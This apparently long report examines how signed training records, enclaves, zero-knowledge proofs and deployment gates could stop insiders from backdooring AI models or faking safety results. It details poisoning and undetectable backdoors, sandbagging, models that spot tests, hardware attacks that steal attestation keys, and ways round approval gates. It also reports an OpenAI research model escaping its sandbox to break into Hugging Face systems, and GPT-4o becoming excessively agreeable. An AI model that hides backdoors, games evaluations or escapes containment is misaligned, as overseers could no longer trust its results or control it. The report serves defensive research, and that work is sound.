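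Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. This study suggests that the number of documents matters more. But its main experiments tested only a crude backdoor that made models produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than subtle sabotage. A similar pattern appeared in smaller experiments on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. The study doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

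Banerjee and Aarne use the figure to show how hard it is to filter out poison. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker would then need about 250,000 poisoned documents for 250 to get through, which would still be only 0.00029% of the training text. They assume that the result holds for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the study, so their calculation illustrates the problem rather than predicting what an attack would take.

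An employee can also read the filtering code, write poisoned examples that pass it and add them to private data for the last stages of training, whereas an outsider must publish poisoned text and hope that the company collects it. Banerjee and Aarne describe one experiment, *Phantom Transfer*, in which a language model failed to identify the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. In another, on "inductive backdoors", neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data. The model learned both by generalising from individually harmless examples.

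### Backdoors that no practical test can find

If the lab can't rely on finding the poison in the data, finding the backdoor in the finished model may be infeasible too, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved for some cases in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One of their proofs uses signatures to hide the backdoor.

In that construction, the attacker starts with an ordinary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid under the attacker's public key, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. If the signature scheme is secure, such a tester, with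 realistic computing power, has at most a negligible chance of finding an input on which the altered and original models differ.

This proof covers black-box testing, in which the tester can't look inside the model. Someone who could inspect it might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave another construction, which hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simpler training method that draws many random numbers and then fits a model on top of them. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, but leaves the training data and the rest of the procedure unchanged. The proof for this construction assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors.

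The two proofs rule out a general test that would clear any model of every possible backdoor, so a lab can't replace knowledge of how it trained a model with tests of the result, however many it runs. Neither proof shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, because the black-box construction needs an added component and the stronger result covers only particular, much simpler kinds of model.

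Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits generally missed a narrow secret loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it served.

### Signed records of training

Several groups have proposed signing training records as well as the final weights. CoSAI suggests attestations that link a model to its datasets and to the process that produced it. It also recommends signing as early as possible, because a malicious insider could tamper with the model after training but before publication. Sharif, who proposes a longer chain of records, notes that Sigstore's signatures on model files do not cover the training data.

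Each kind of record would help against different insiders.

| Signed record | Insider it could expose | Insider it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of each dataset on arrival and at the start of training | Engineer who edits the stored data in between | Whoever supplied or chose poisoned data |
| List of all filters and changes to the data | Engineer who weakens a filter or adds examples partway | Engineer whose examples pass the normal filters |
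| Digests of the training code and settings, with the random seeds | Engineer who runs altered code | Administrator who controls the machine that writes the record |
| Checkpoint after each stage of training | Anyone who swaps the weights between stages | Engineer who poisons the training within a stage |
| Digest of the weights at the end of training and at release | Release manager who substitutes other weights | Anyone who corrupted the model earlier |

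The digests are the easiest of these to produce and give the clearest answers. If the weights at release differ from those at the end of training, and nobody has recorded a reason, something is wrong. But a record of poisoned data can be complete and accurate, so somebody still has to examine the data to detect the poisoning.

Lamerton and Roger got encouraging results from having another language model rate samples of their training data. It identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the mixture, although it also flagged more harmless ones. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, less than a thousandth of one percent was poisoned, so an auditor who read a hundred random documents would almost certainly find no poison.

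Data records may therefore be most useful after someone discovers a backdoor. If the lab kept the training data as well as its digest, investigators who know the trigger phrase can search the exact data the model was trained on and see which account added the documents containing the phrase. This works best against simple backdoors, since an inductive backdoor leaves no trigger phrase to search for.

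Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing a filter by planting samples it should catch. If these get through, someone may have weakened the filter. An engineer who knows which samples the lab uses could weaken the filter while making sure it still catches them, so the person who maintains the filter shouldn't also choose the samples.

A complete record of training would take much more storage. Banerjee and Aarne describe saving the weights, data batch, random seeds and other details at every step, which they expect to create major storage bottlenecks. For the trillion-parameter model, a run of 100,000 steps would produce 200,000 terabytes of weights alone. The lab could instead store only a digest for most steps and keep occasional full checkpoints. An auditor could then repeat the training from one checkpoint and check whether it led to the next.

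That audit would work only if repeated training gave the same result, which it usually doesn't. Liu and Tsai ran into this problem with a far smaller calculation. They recomputed a set of calibration statistics for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, using the publisher's weights and text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The differences were tiny, but an auditor who compares digests can't distinguish a tiny difference from a large one. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that others can replicate exactly.

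Random numbers also need protection, as Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction shows. Recording a seed doesn't help if the engineer tried thousands of seeds and kept a convenient one. The lab could first sign the digests of its code and data, then take the seed from a public source that nobody at the lab controls. An auditor would still need to confirm that training used that seed.

The value of these records depends on who produces them. If the engineer's script writes the data record, the engineer can leave out the poisoned file. A separate team, or a system the engineer can't alter, should compute the digests and hold the signing key. This separation gives little protection against an executive with authority over both teams. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists AI company executives among those a secretly loyal model might serve. Such an executive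 could order the engineers to add the poisoned file and the record-keepers to omit it. The executive would be harder to catch if every copy of the records stayed inside the company.

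## What does a signed evaluation result establish?

The signature on record E shows only that someone used the evaluation team's account, and that person may not have run any test. E also gives the digest of the weights, but nothing shows that those weights were on the test machine. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects to signed receipts for AI answers on similar grounds, because the receipts come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

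The lab could support E with stronger evidence by running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a hardware-isolated area of a chip that can sign a report of the software loaded in it. Or it could produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a fixed set of weights gave certain answers, without revealing the weights.

| Evidence behind E | What it shows | Who could still falsify the result |
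|---|---|---|
| Signed report | Someone with the team's account made the claim | The evaluator, or anyone who can use the account |
| Run inside a TEE | Which model, questions and test code the machine loaded | Someone with physical access to the machine, a chip-vendor employee with access to its keys, or whoever controls a setting that the report leaves out |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave these answers to these questions | Whoever marks the answers, or commits to weights that customers will never use |

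### How remote attestation works

An enclave can show a distant customer which software it has loaded, a process called remote attestation. Most current systems protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a customer checks one:

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program.
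2. **Signature.** The chip puts these digests in a report and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. **Nonce.** The customer supplies a new random number, called a nonce, and the report must contain it. Otherwise an administrator could send a report from last month, before someone changed the software.
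4. **Comparison.** The customer compares the digests with the expected ones. To find out what to expect, the customer, or someone they trust, builds the software from its public source code.

The enclave also creates a key pair when it starts and includes the public key in the report. If every digest matches, the customer can use that key to set up an encrypted channel and send secret questions to the enclave without the machine's operator being able to read them.

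The last step requires a reproducible build, one that produces exactly the same bytes every time. Without it, the customer learns that the machine is running some fixed program but can't connect that program to source code anyone has inspected. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes compiling the program inside an enclave as another way to establish that connection. Neither method covers the chip's lowest-level software, which is closed-source, so the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

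A report can be genuine and still leave out something important. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. A security audit of WhatsApp's enclave design also emphasised this problem, which can arise from settings that the program reads as it starts. At the example lab, an evaluator could use an unmeasured setting to give the model a much stricter system prompt without changing the test code. The model would then refuse more requests, but every digest would still match.

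The measurement also describes the machine as it was at launch. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test altered its own weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would need additional software that keeps measuring, because an attacker who takes over the operating system after launch can replace files the chip has already measured, as Gloria Z explains.

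### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test for a developer who won't share the model's weights and an auditor who won't share the test questions. Each encrypts their secrets and sends them to an enclave, which runs the auditor's code on the model and outputs one overall result. The enclave signs a statement linking this result to digests of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

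The design has six goals. Outsiders should be able to verify which model the auditor tested and which version of the test the auditor used. The weights and questions should stay confidential, while the digests and the steps for building the software should be public. The enclave should keep nothing between sessions. Users who later talk to the model should be able to verify that each answer came from the version the auditor tested.

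Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers can intercept, alter or fake messages on the network. They also consider attackers with physical or administrative access, who might copy the memory, return the machine to an earlier state or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They exclude attacks that only block the service, and they trust the enclave's maker.

With this design, an evaluator could no longer invent E's score or test a different model. But somebody still writes the code that decides what counts as a refusal. If the code counts "I shouldn't, but here is how" as a refusal, the enclave will record the digest of the bad code and sign the inflated score. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and a regulator agree on the code and questions in advance, which helps if the regulator reads them carefully.

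Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarisation and toxic answers. Nitro offered no graphics chips (GPUs), so the model ran on an ordinary processor, and it was quantised to 4 bits to fit in memory. The table compares its cost with that of two set-ups outside an enclave. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

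| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. In the same measurements, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the overhead came from the slow processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU that supports enclaves to reduce it to about five times.

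The benchmark scores also differed somewhat. The quantised model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 58.9% and 2.6% for the unquantised model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could test a quantised copy, treat its result as a valid approximation, and deploy the full model. This would be risky at the example lab, because an engineer can design weights that behave differently after quantisation.

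### The Gemini pilot

Trask and colleagues went on to test a commercial model on a GPU inside an enclave. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the pilot's participants had separate roles:

| Participant | Role | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Supplied the model and the cloud machine | Weights and the code that runs the model |
| MLCommons, an industry group | Supplied questions from its AILuminate safety benchmark | Questions that no model had ever processed |
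| AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing | Encrypted the questions and judged the answers | The questions, from Google |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | Ran a second test, on harmful content in Singapore's context | Its own set of questions |
| OpenMined, a non-profit | Supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange | Nothing of its own |

In 2024, OpenMined had tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, using the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. That trial involved no valuable secrets, but the Gemini pilot protected assets that both sides wanted to keep private.

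The enclave ran on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor. Its signed report covered the software the machine had loaded, including the operating system and PySyft. AVERI could check this report before sending the questions. PySyft runs code only after both sides approve it. Either side can black out parts of its own code if those parts call only functions from an approved list. No function on that list can send data out of the enclave.

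AVERI's own staff decrypted and judged the answers, so the hardware's report doesn't show whether they judged correctly. An AVERI employee could have misreported the result. The paper gives no scores, since the pilot tested the procedure rather than Gemini's safety.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. AVERI could not inspect all the code that runs Gemini, or check all of it against the approved list, because removing Google's proprietary functions would have been too difficult. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because these need private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* points out that customers can run a verification service themselves, which would have removed one need to trust Google.

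These gaps weaken Trask and colleagues' general argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat a customer. In the pilot, the cloud company, Google, also owned the model. An insider who wanted a better score for Gemini might have worked for the same company that ran the machine, verified the report and wrote the code that nobody outside could read. Nobody has suggested that an insider cheated, but an independent cloud provider would have made cheating much harder.

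The pilot showed that speed is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and name legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the enclave reduced throughput by 2.9% when handling 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when handling one. But the largest models need many GPUs, and extending an enclave across a cluster remains future work.

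### Audits with several parties

An audit may involve more than two parties. A government institute might hold the questions, a second company might supply the program that marks the answers, and a regulator might want to verify the result without seeing either. *Cove* (2026) argues that researchers have built a custom protocol for each arrangement, and so have to establish the chain of trust again whenever the parties or their secrets change. Its framework combines attested computations into multi-stage workflows that auditors can reuse. The open-source version runs on Intel's enclaves and has completed a confidential benchmark end to end.

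At the example lab, one stage could run the model on the institute's questions and another could mark the answers. The regulator would need evidence that the second stage marked the first stage's answers, which a list of approved components doesn't provide. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes the Cocos AI platform because its signed manifest names the datasets and programs but does not define how data moves between them. An administrator who could redirect the data might have the approved marking program score answers from a more cautious model.

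### Attacks on the hardware

All of these designs assume that nobody can extract the chip's signing key or interfere with the enclave's memory. In October 2025, university researchers published three attacks that broke this assumption. Each attack uses a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory:

- Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses. It broke the isolation of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves.
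- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observed the encrypted memory traffic of an SGX machine and recovered its attestation key.
- TEE.fail, from largely the same researchers as WireTap, extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory. With equipment costing under $1,000, it extracted attestation keys from machines with current Intel enclaves. The researchers then used stolen keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran in the protected virtual machine, but they did not extract the chip's own attestation key.

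To encrypt memory quickly, these chips always turn the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually infer secrets from them. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. They designed the enclaves mainly to protect cloud customers from other software on the machine, including software an administrator controls, and they expect data centres to keep intruders away from the hardware.

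That reply does little to address the risk from insiders. At the example lab, the people with access to the test machine work for the company that wants a good score. A technician who extracted the attestation key could use any computer to sign a report for a test that never took place, and the report would pass the cloud company's checks. E would then be no more reliable than an ordinary signed report, although it would look much more convincing. Schnabl and colleagues, who published before these attacks, had relied on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access.

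The cloud company could insist on a test in a third party's data centre and accept reports only from chips that it knows are there. It could also ask for the same test on enclaves from two manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result harder to falsify but the weights and questions easier to steal, because breaking either enclave exposes them.

A criminal with access to the manufacturer's keys does not need the test machine. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a chip key can in principle produce valid reports for any software without a chip. An insider at a chip company could therefore forge evidence about every developer that relies on its products. Gloria Z considers this dependence on a few manufacturers the biggest open problem.

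Gloria Z nevertheless defends enclaves in the same analysis, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Gloria Z argues that physical limits on what a machine can do are more robust than promises, and that companies already have commercial reasons to improve enclaves because customers want private AI services. Enclaves could also let outsiders verify, without reading users' conversations, that a developer applies its safety checks. Gloria Z considers the security flaws numerous but fixable, and points to projects that publish chip designs for anyone to inspect.

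However, manufacturers have little commercial reason to make chips that withstand an attacker with a circuit board and unlimited access, and open chip designs remain rare. Gloria Z concedes that extracting keys physically would be fairly easy in a treaty dispute between states, which have their own machines and may have influence over the manufacturers. An AI company has similar access to its own test machines. In a safety evaluation, an enclave therefore protects well against a dishonest evaluator who works remotely, but much less well against the company that has the machines on its premises.

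### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the chip manufacturer. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a language model, the statement is that certain secret weights produced a given answer to a given question. The prover first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and expresses each step of the calculation as equations. Checking billions of equations one at a time would take too long, so the prover combines them using random numbers that it can't predict. If any equation is false, the combined check will almost certainly fail.

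Producing these proofs used to be slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a much larger model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another fast system the same month. A third approach, SLP, saves time by proving only a random sample of the calculation.

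| System | Model | Reported cost | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (16.15 billion used for each token) | 70 to 95 times ordinary use | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times ordinary use | No |
| SLP | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 blocks | No |

The FlashProve overhead comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the SLP figures come from Song. Such overhead is a serious obstacle for a service that answers millions of users, but much less so for an evaluation. Sable proves 4,096 tokens on one GPU in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. If each of E's 1,000 questions and its answer together came to 4,096 tokens, the whole proof would take about 26 hours and cost $64.

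Sable reveals some information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is only twenty evaluations the size of E. A lab that wants to keep its weights secret would need something like FlashProve, whose proofs hide the weights.

#### What the proofs leave out

Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Ordinary models round as they go, and their results can vary with the order of additions, so their calculations are difficult to prove exactly. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The two FlashProve figures Solberg quotes are better, with disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Since a different token near the start of an answer can turn a refusal into compliance, the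 lab would have to serve the whole-number version to customers or test the ordinary version separately.

A proof may also cover less of the answer than a reader expects. By default, each FlashProve proof checks a single token, and according to Solberg, a truncated reply passes as a shorter reply. This matters for E because a model may apologize and then comply. An evaluator could keep the apology and delete the rest, and the proof would still verify. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop.

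Sampling can miss small changes. Suppose the model refused 975 requests, five short of the pass mark. A dishonest evaluator would need to alter only five answers. SLP checks three of about 160 internal blocks at random, so if altering one block were enough to change an answer, each change would have about a 2% chance of detection. The evaluator would escape detection on all five about nine times out of ten. Song's own sampled system has a similar limit, and Song says it isn't meant to catch small changes to the output. Both systems suit customers who suspect that a provider is saving money by using a cheaper model, since that substitution would affect most of the calculation.

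Even with a complete proof, the developer still chooses the weights. Song describes the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which a provider commits to weights that make a nominally large model do very little computation. A lab insider could commit to a model that refuses everything and prove an excellent score. The cloud company would have to confirm that the commitment refers to the same weights as W and D. It would also need to score the answers itself or ask for a proof that covers the scoring.

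### Misleading scores

Suppose the lab solves all these problems, so that nobody doubts the model in W refused 988 of these 1,000 requests. The score may still give a false impression of how safe the model is.

#### Choosing the best result

A developer can run many tests and publish only one result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and then published the top scorer. A signed score for that model would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the other variants were tested.

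A lab can get a pass by chance if it tries often enough. A variant that refuses harmful requests 97.5% of the time, just below E's pass mark of 98%, has about an 18% chance of passing a single run of 1,000 requests. If the lab tests ten such variants once each, the chance that at least one passes is about 86%. With 27 variants, it is over 99%.

An enclave doesn't prevent a lab from testing several variants of a model and reporting only the best result, because the enclave's report covers one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the same physical machine could be running a second virtual machine with a different model. The regulator could require the lab to register every test before it starts, but an engineer might still try the variants privately and register only the most promising. Secret questions are a better defence. If an outside institute keeps the questions and allows one attempt,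 the lab can't find out in advance which variant will do best on them.

#### Leaked questions

E includes the digest of the test suite, which shows that nobody changed the questions after the test, but not who had read them before. An engineer at the lab who can open the test suite could train the model to refuse those 1,000 requests and few others, and both W and E would still be accurate.

Test questions can also leak by accident when they end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmarks in about half of 31 models, and a 2026 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues that found such leaks raise scores more in larger models. Questions can also leak during ordinary testing through a developer's online service, because the developer receives every question. The Gemini pilot therefore used questions that no model had seen. This protection ends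 if the evaluator reuses the questions elsewhere without an enclave.

#### Weak elicitation

Evaluators call their efforts to bring out what a model can do elicitation. A weak test might ask each harmful question once, in plain words, whereas a determined user would rephrase it, split it into innocent-looking parts or keep trying. E's twelve failures in 1,000 are a rate of 1.2%. If every request had that chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, a user who tried one request 100 times would have about a 70% chance of getting one. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

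An insider who wants the model to pass therefore does not need to falsify anything. The head of evaluation could limit the test to one attempt per question, citing the cost or the release date. E's claim would be more useful if it stated the number of attempts, the attack methods the testers tried and how long they spent. The cloud company could then judge whether the effort resembled what real users will do.

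#### Models that recognise tests

Finally, a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act on it, and newer models may do better or worse, but it is unsafe to assume that a model can't tell the difference.

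Van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, deliberately got language models to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. They also trained some models to hide abilities unless the user gave a password. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave would sign the misleading score from such a model, because the model did give those answers, even though they list deliberate underperformance among the problems that motivate attestable audits.

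An enclave could make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. It has few connections to the outside world, so a test of an AI agent has to use imitation websites and email accounts, which the model might notice. At the example lab, an engineer could go further and train the model to refuse whenever a request resembles the test suite's style, a kind of backdoor that improves its score. To detect this, the cloud company could compare E's refusal rate with the rate on similar requests from real users. That comparison requires evidence about the deployed model as well as the tested one.

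## What does a signed deployment approval establish?

Record D connects the model the lab tested to the model customers use. It contains the digests of W, E and the serving configuration, along with an expiry date. A valid signature on D shows that someone used the release manager's key to approve this combination, but it doesn't show that anyone is running it. For that, the serving system has to block any model without a matching approval.

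### How the gate works

At the cloud company that hosts the example lab's model, the check could go like this:

1. An operator asks the serving system to start a model.
2. The gate, a program that the operator can't alter, hashes the weights and the configuration that the system is about to load.
3. It checks W, E and D against the verifier policy, including whether the digests from step 2 match those in the records.
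4. If everything matches, it gives the server a short-lived credential. Without this credential, the server can't receive users' requests.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has used a gate like this for ordinary software for years. Borg starts programs on Google's servers, and Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) controls which programs Borg may start. When Google (2019) first described BAB publicly, it defined insider risk to include an outsider who has stolen an employee's credentials. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) present the system as Google's current practice.

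Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (BAB) describes how an isolated build system compiles reviewed source code and signs provenance for the result. When someone asks Borg to run the program, BAB checks the program and its settings against that service's policy. If they comply, Borg issues a certificate that the program needs to identify itself to other services. The check applies even to people with permission to deploy, so BAB doesn't have to determine whether an employee is malicious or careless, or has a hacked account.

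Settings go through the same review as code, which stops an engineer acting alone from changing a command-line option. BAB also rechecks running programs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners if one no longer meets the current policy.

The document gives no figures for how many attacks BAB has stopped. It also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, notably iterative development of machine-learning code. Google uses other controls for that work, but the document doesn't describe them. The precedent is therefore weakest for the kind of work AI developers do most.

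### Ways around an intact approval

An insider can often get a different model or configuration into use without forging or altering D. Countering each method requires a different field in the record or a different rule at the gate.

#### Changing something that D does not name

D's configuration covers the filters, tools and system prompt, but an insider could still add adapter weights or change the rule that decides which model receives a request.

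A configuration can also refer to content instead of containing it. If it tells the server to fetch the system prompt from an internal web address, the digest covers only the address, and anyone who can edit the page can change the model's instructions. To prevent this, the lab should include a digest of every item the server loads, and the server should reject anything without a matching digest. This won't work for web search results, which change constantly, but the configuration can list the permitted sources.

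#### Using the emergency override

Operators need a way to bypass the gate when an outage causes it to block a legitimate repair. BAB has an emergency flag for this, and the engineer must give a reason to use it. BAB logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service.

These measures make misuse easy to trace, but a harmful configuration could serve users for hours before anyone acts on the notification. The usual response to an outage is to return to the last working version, so the example lab could limit its override to configurations it has approved before and not withdrawn. An override for any other configuration would need a second person's signature and would expire after a few hours. The security team should also investigate the outage itself, because an insider could cause one as an excuse to use the override.

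#### Editing the verifier policy

The gate accepts D because the verifier policy lists the release manager's public key. An administrator could add another key to that list and sign a new approval with it. At Google, changes to a BAB policy need review, just as other code changes do. But a service with an approved exception can have a policy that disables BAB, so granting exceptions needs as much scrutiny as editing the rules.

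The cloud company can protect itself by writing its own policy and storing it where nobody at the lab can edit it. For models that the lab serves itself, the people who request approvals shouldn't control the policy. The gate should also log the digest of the policy it applied each time, so that an auditor can see which rules applied.

#### Reusing an approval

Suppose someone discovers an easy way around the model's refusals in April, and the lab fixes it in version 1.1. D remains valid until 9 September, so for about five months an insider could put version 1.0 back into service and every signature would verify.

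The lab needs a way to revoke D early, such as a signed list of withdrawn approvals. The gate has to check the list when the model starts and while it runs. If the gate can't reach the list, it should stop the model after a short grace period. Otherwise an insider could keep using a withdrawn approval by blocking the connection.

Some reasons for revoking an approval are foreseeable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The example lab could write such conditions into D.

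An insider could also reuse D for a different audience. D states that the lab "may serve these weights" but doesn't specify to whom, so an approval meant for 200 invited testers would also open the gate for a public release. D should name the permitted users and the host.

#### Running the model inside the company

The cloud company's gate controls only what the cloud company serves. A lab researcher with access to the weights could load them on a research machine without any approval.

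This can be dangerous even if the lab never releases the model. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got around its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI had no plans to release that model, so a check at release would never have applied to it.

The lab could encrypt its weights and give the decryption key only to machines that present an approval, with separate approvals for research, staff use and public release. OpenAI has since built a related system, the Control Room, which can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. For frontier models, output also stops if the Control Room fails. An approval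 check built into the same infrastructure would be hard to bypass with a new script, but it wouldn't stop someone who had copied the decrypted weights to another machine.

With these changes, the example lab's approval might look like this:

```
D  (deployment approval, revised)
   subject   digests of W, E and the serving configuration
   covers    every file, adapter, prompt, filter, tool and routing
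             rule that the server loads
   use       public service, on the named cloud company's machines
   number    14 (the gate refuses lower numbers)
   valid     12 March to 12 April 2026, unless revoked
   void if   someone finds a general way around the refusals, or
             the questions in E turn out to have leaked
   signer    the release manager's key, in an HSM
```

Software can enforce most of these fields, but a person has to notice when a "void if" condition is met. The rules for overrides and policy changes belong in the verifier policy, because an insider who can edit the policy could make the gate ignore anything in D.

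### The changes to Grok's instructions

A gate that checked the serving configuration would have been relevant to both of xAI's 2025 incidents. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump in Grok's system prompt, which xAI doesn't keep secret. eWeek reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee who, he said, hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, and said code reviewers had missed it. xAI reversed the change after users complained, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

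The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and xAI didn't disclose who made it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes how Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. This went on for several hours, and users were again the ones who noticed, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

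xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to let the public comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI attributed both Grok incidents to the prompt, so a signature on the model's weights would have verified throughout. A gate like the example lab's would probably have stopped the May change, because whoever made it had bypassed review and would have had no approval for the new prompt. It might not have stopped the February change, because reviewers could have overlooked the new instruction and approved the configuration containing it. The signed approval would then have shown whose key signed it.

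Users discovered the first change because they could read the prompt, and the second because the answers were absurd. They might never have discovered a slight political slant in a secret prompt.

A published prompt doesn't fully explain a model's behaviour either. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had other ways of steering the model, such as further training. New search results could also explain the difference, and outsiders had no record they could use to tell which explanation was right.

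In July, xAI blamed antisemitic answers from Grok on a prompt containing a sentence that didn't appear in its published prompt history. The programmer Simon Willison pointed this out, noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and recommended automating the updates. Even with automatic updates, users would still need evidence that the running system had loaded the published text.

### Which model is behind the name?

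Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send requests through an API and know the model only by a name such as gpt-4o. The company can change the weights, prompt or filters and keep the name.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define such a name as stable over a set of occasions, such as all requests from one country in one month, if users who use it reach the same configuration every time. If the name isn't stable, a safety result may be true of the system the evaluators tested, but later users can't tell whether it applies to theirs.

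Ristea and Mavroudis give an example from April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o the week before couldn't know whether their findings still held. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

OpenAI's API could also return a more precise label with each answer, a "system fingerprint" that was supposed to identify the configuration that had produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints for six model names. They found that the fingerprint was not stable for any of the names, even though they always sent the same prompt with the same settings from the same account.

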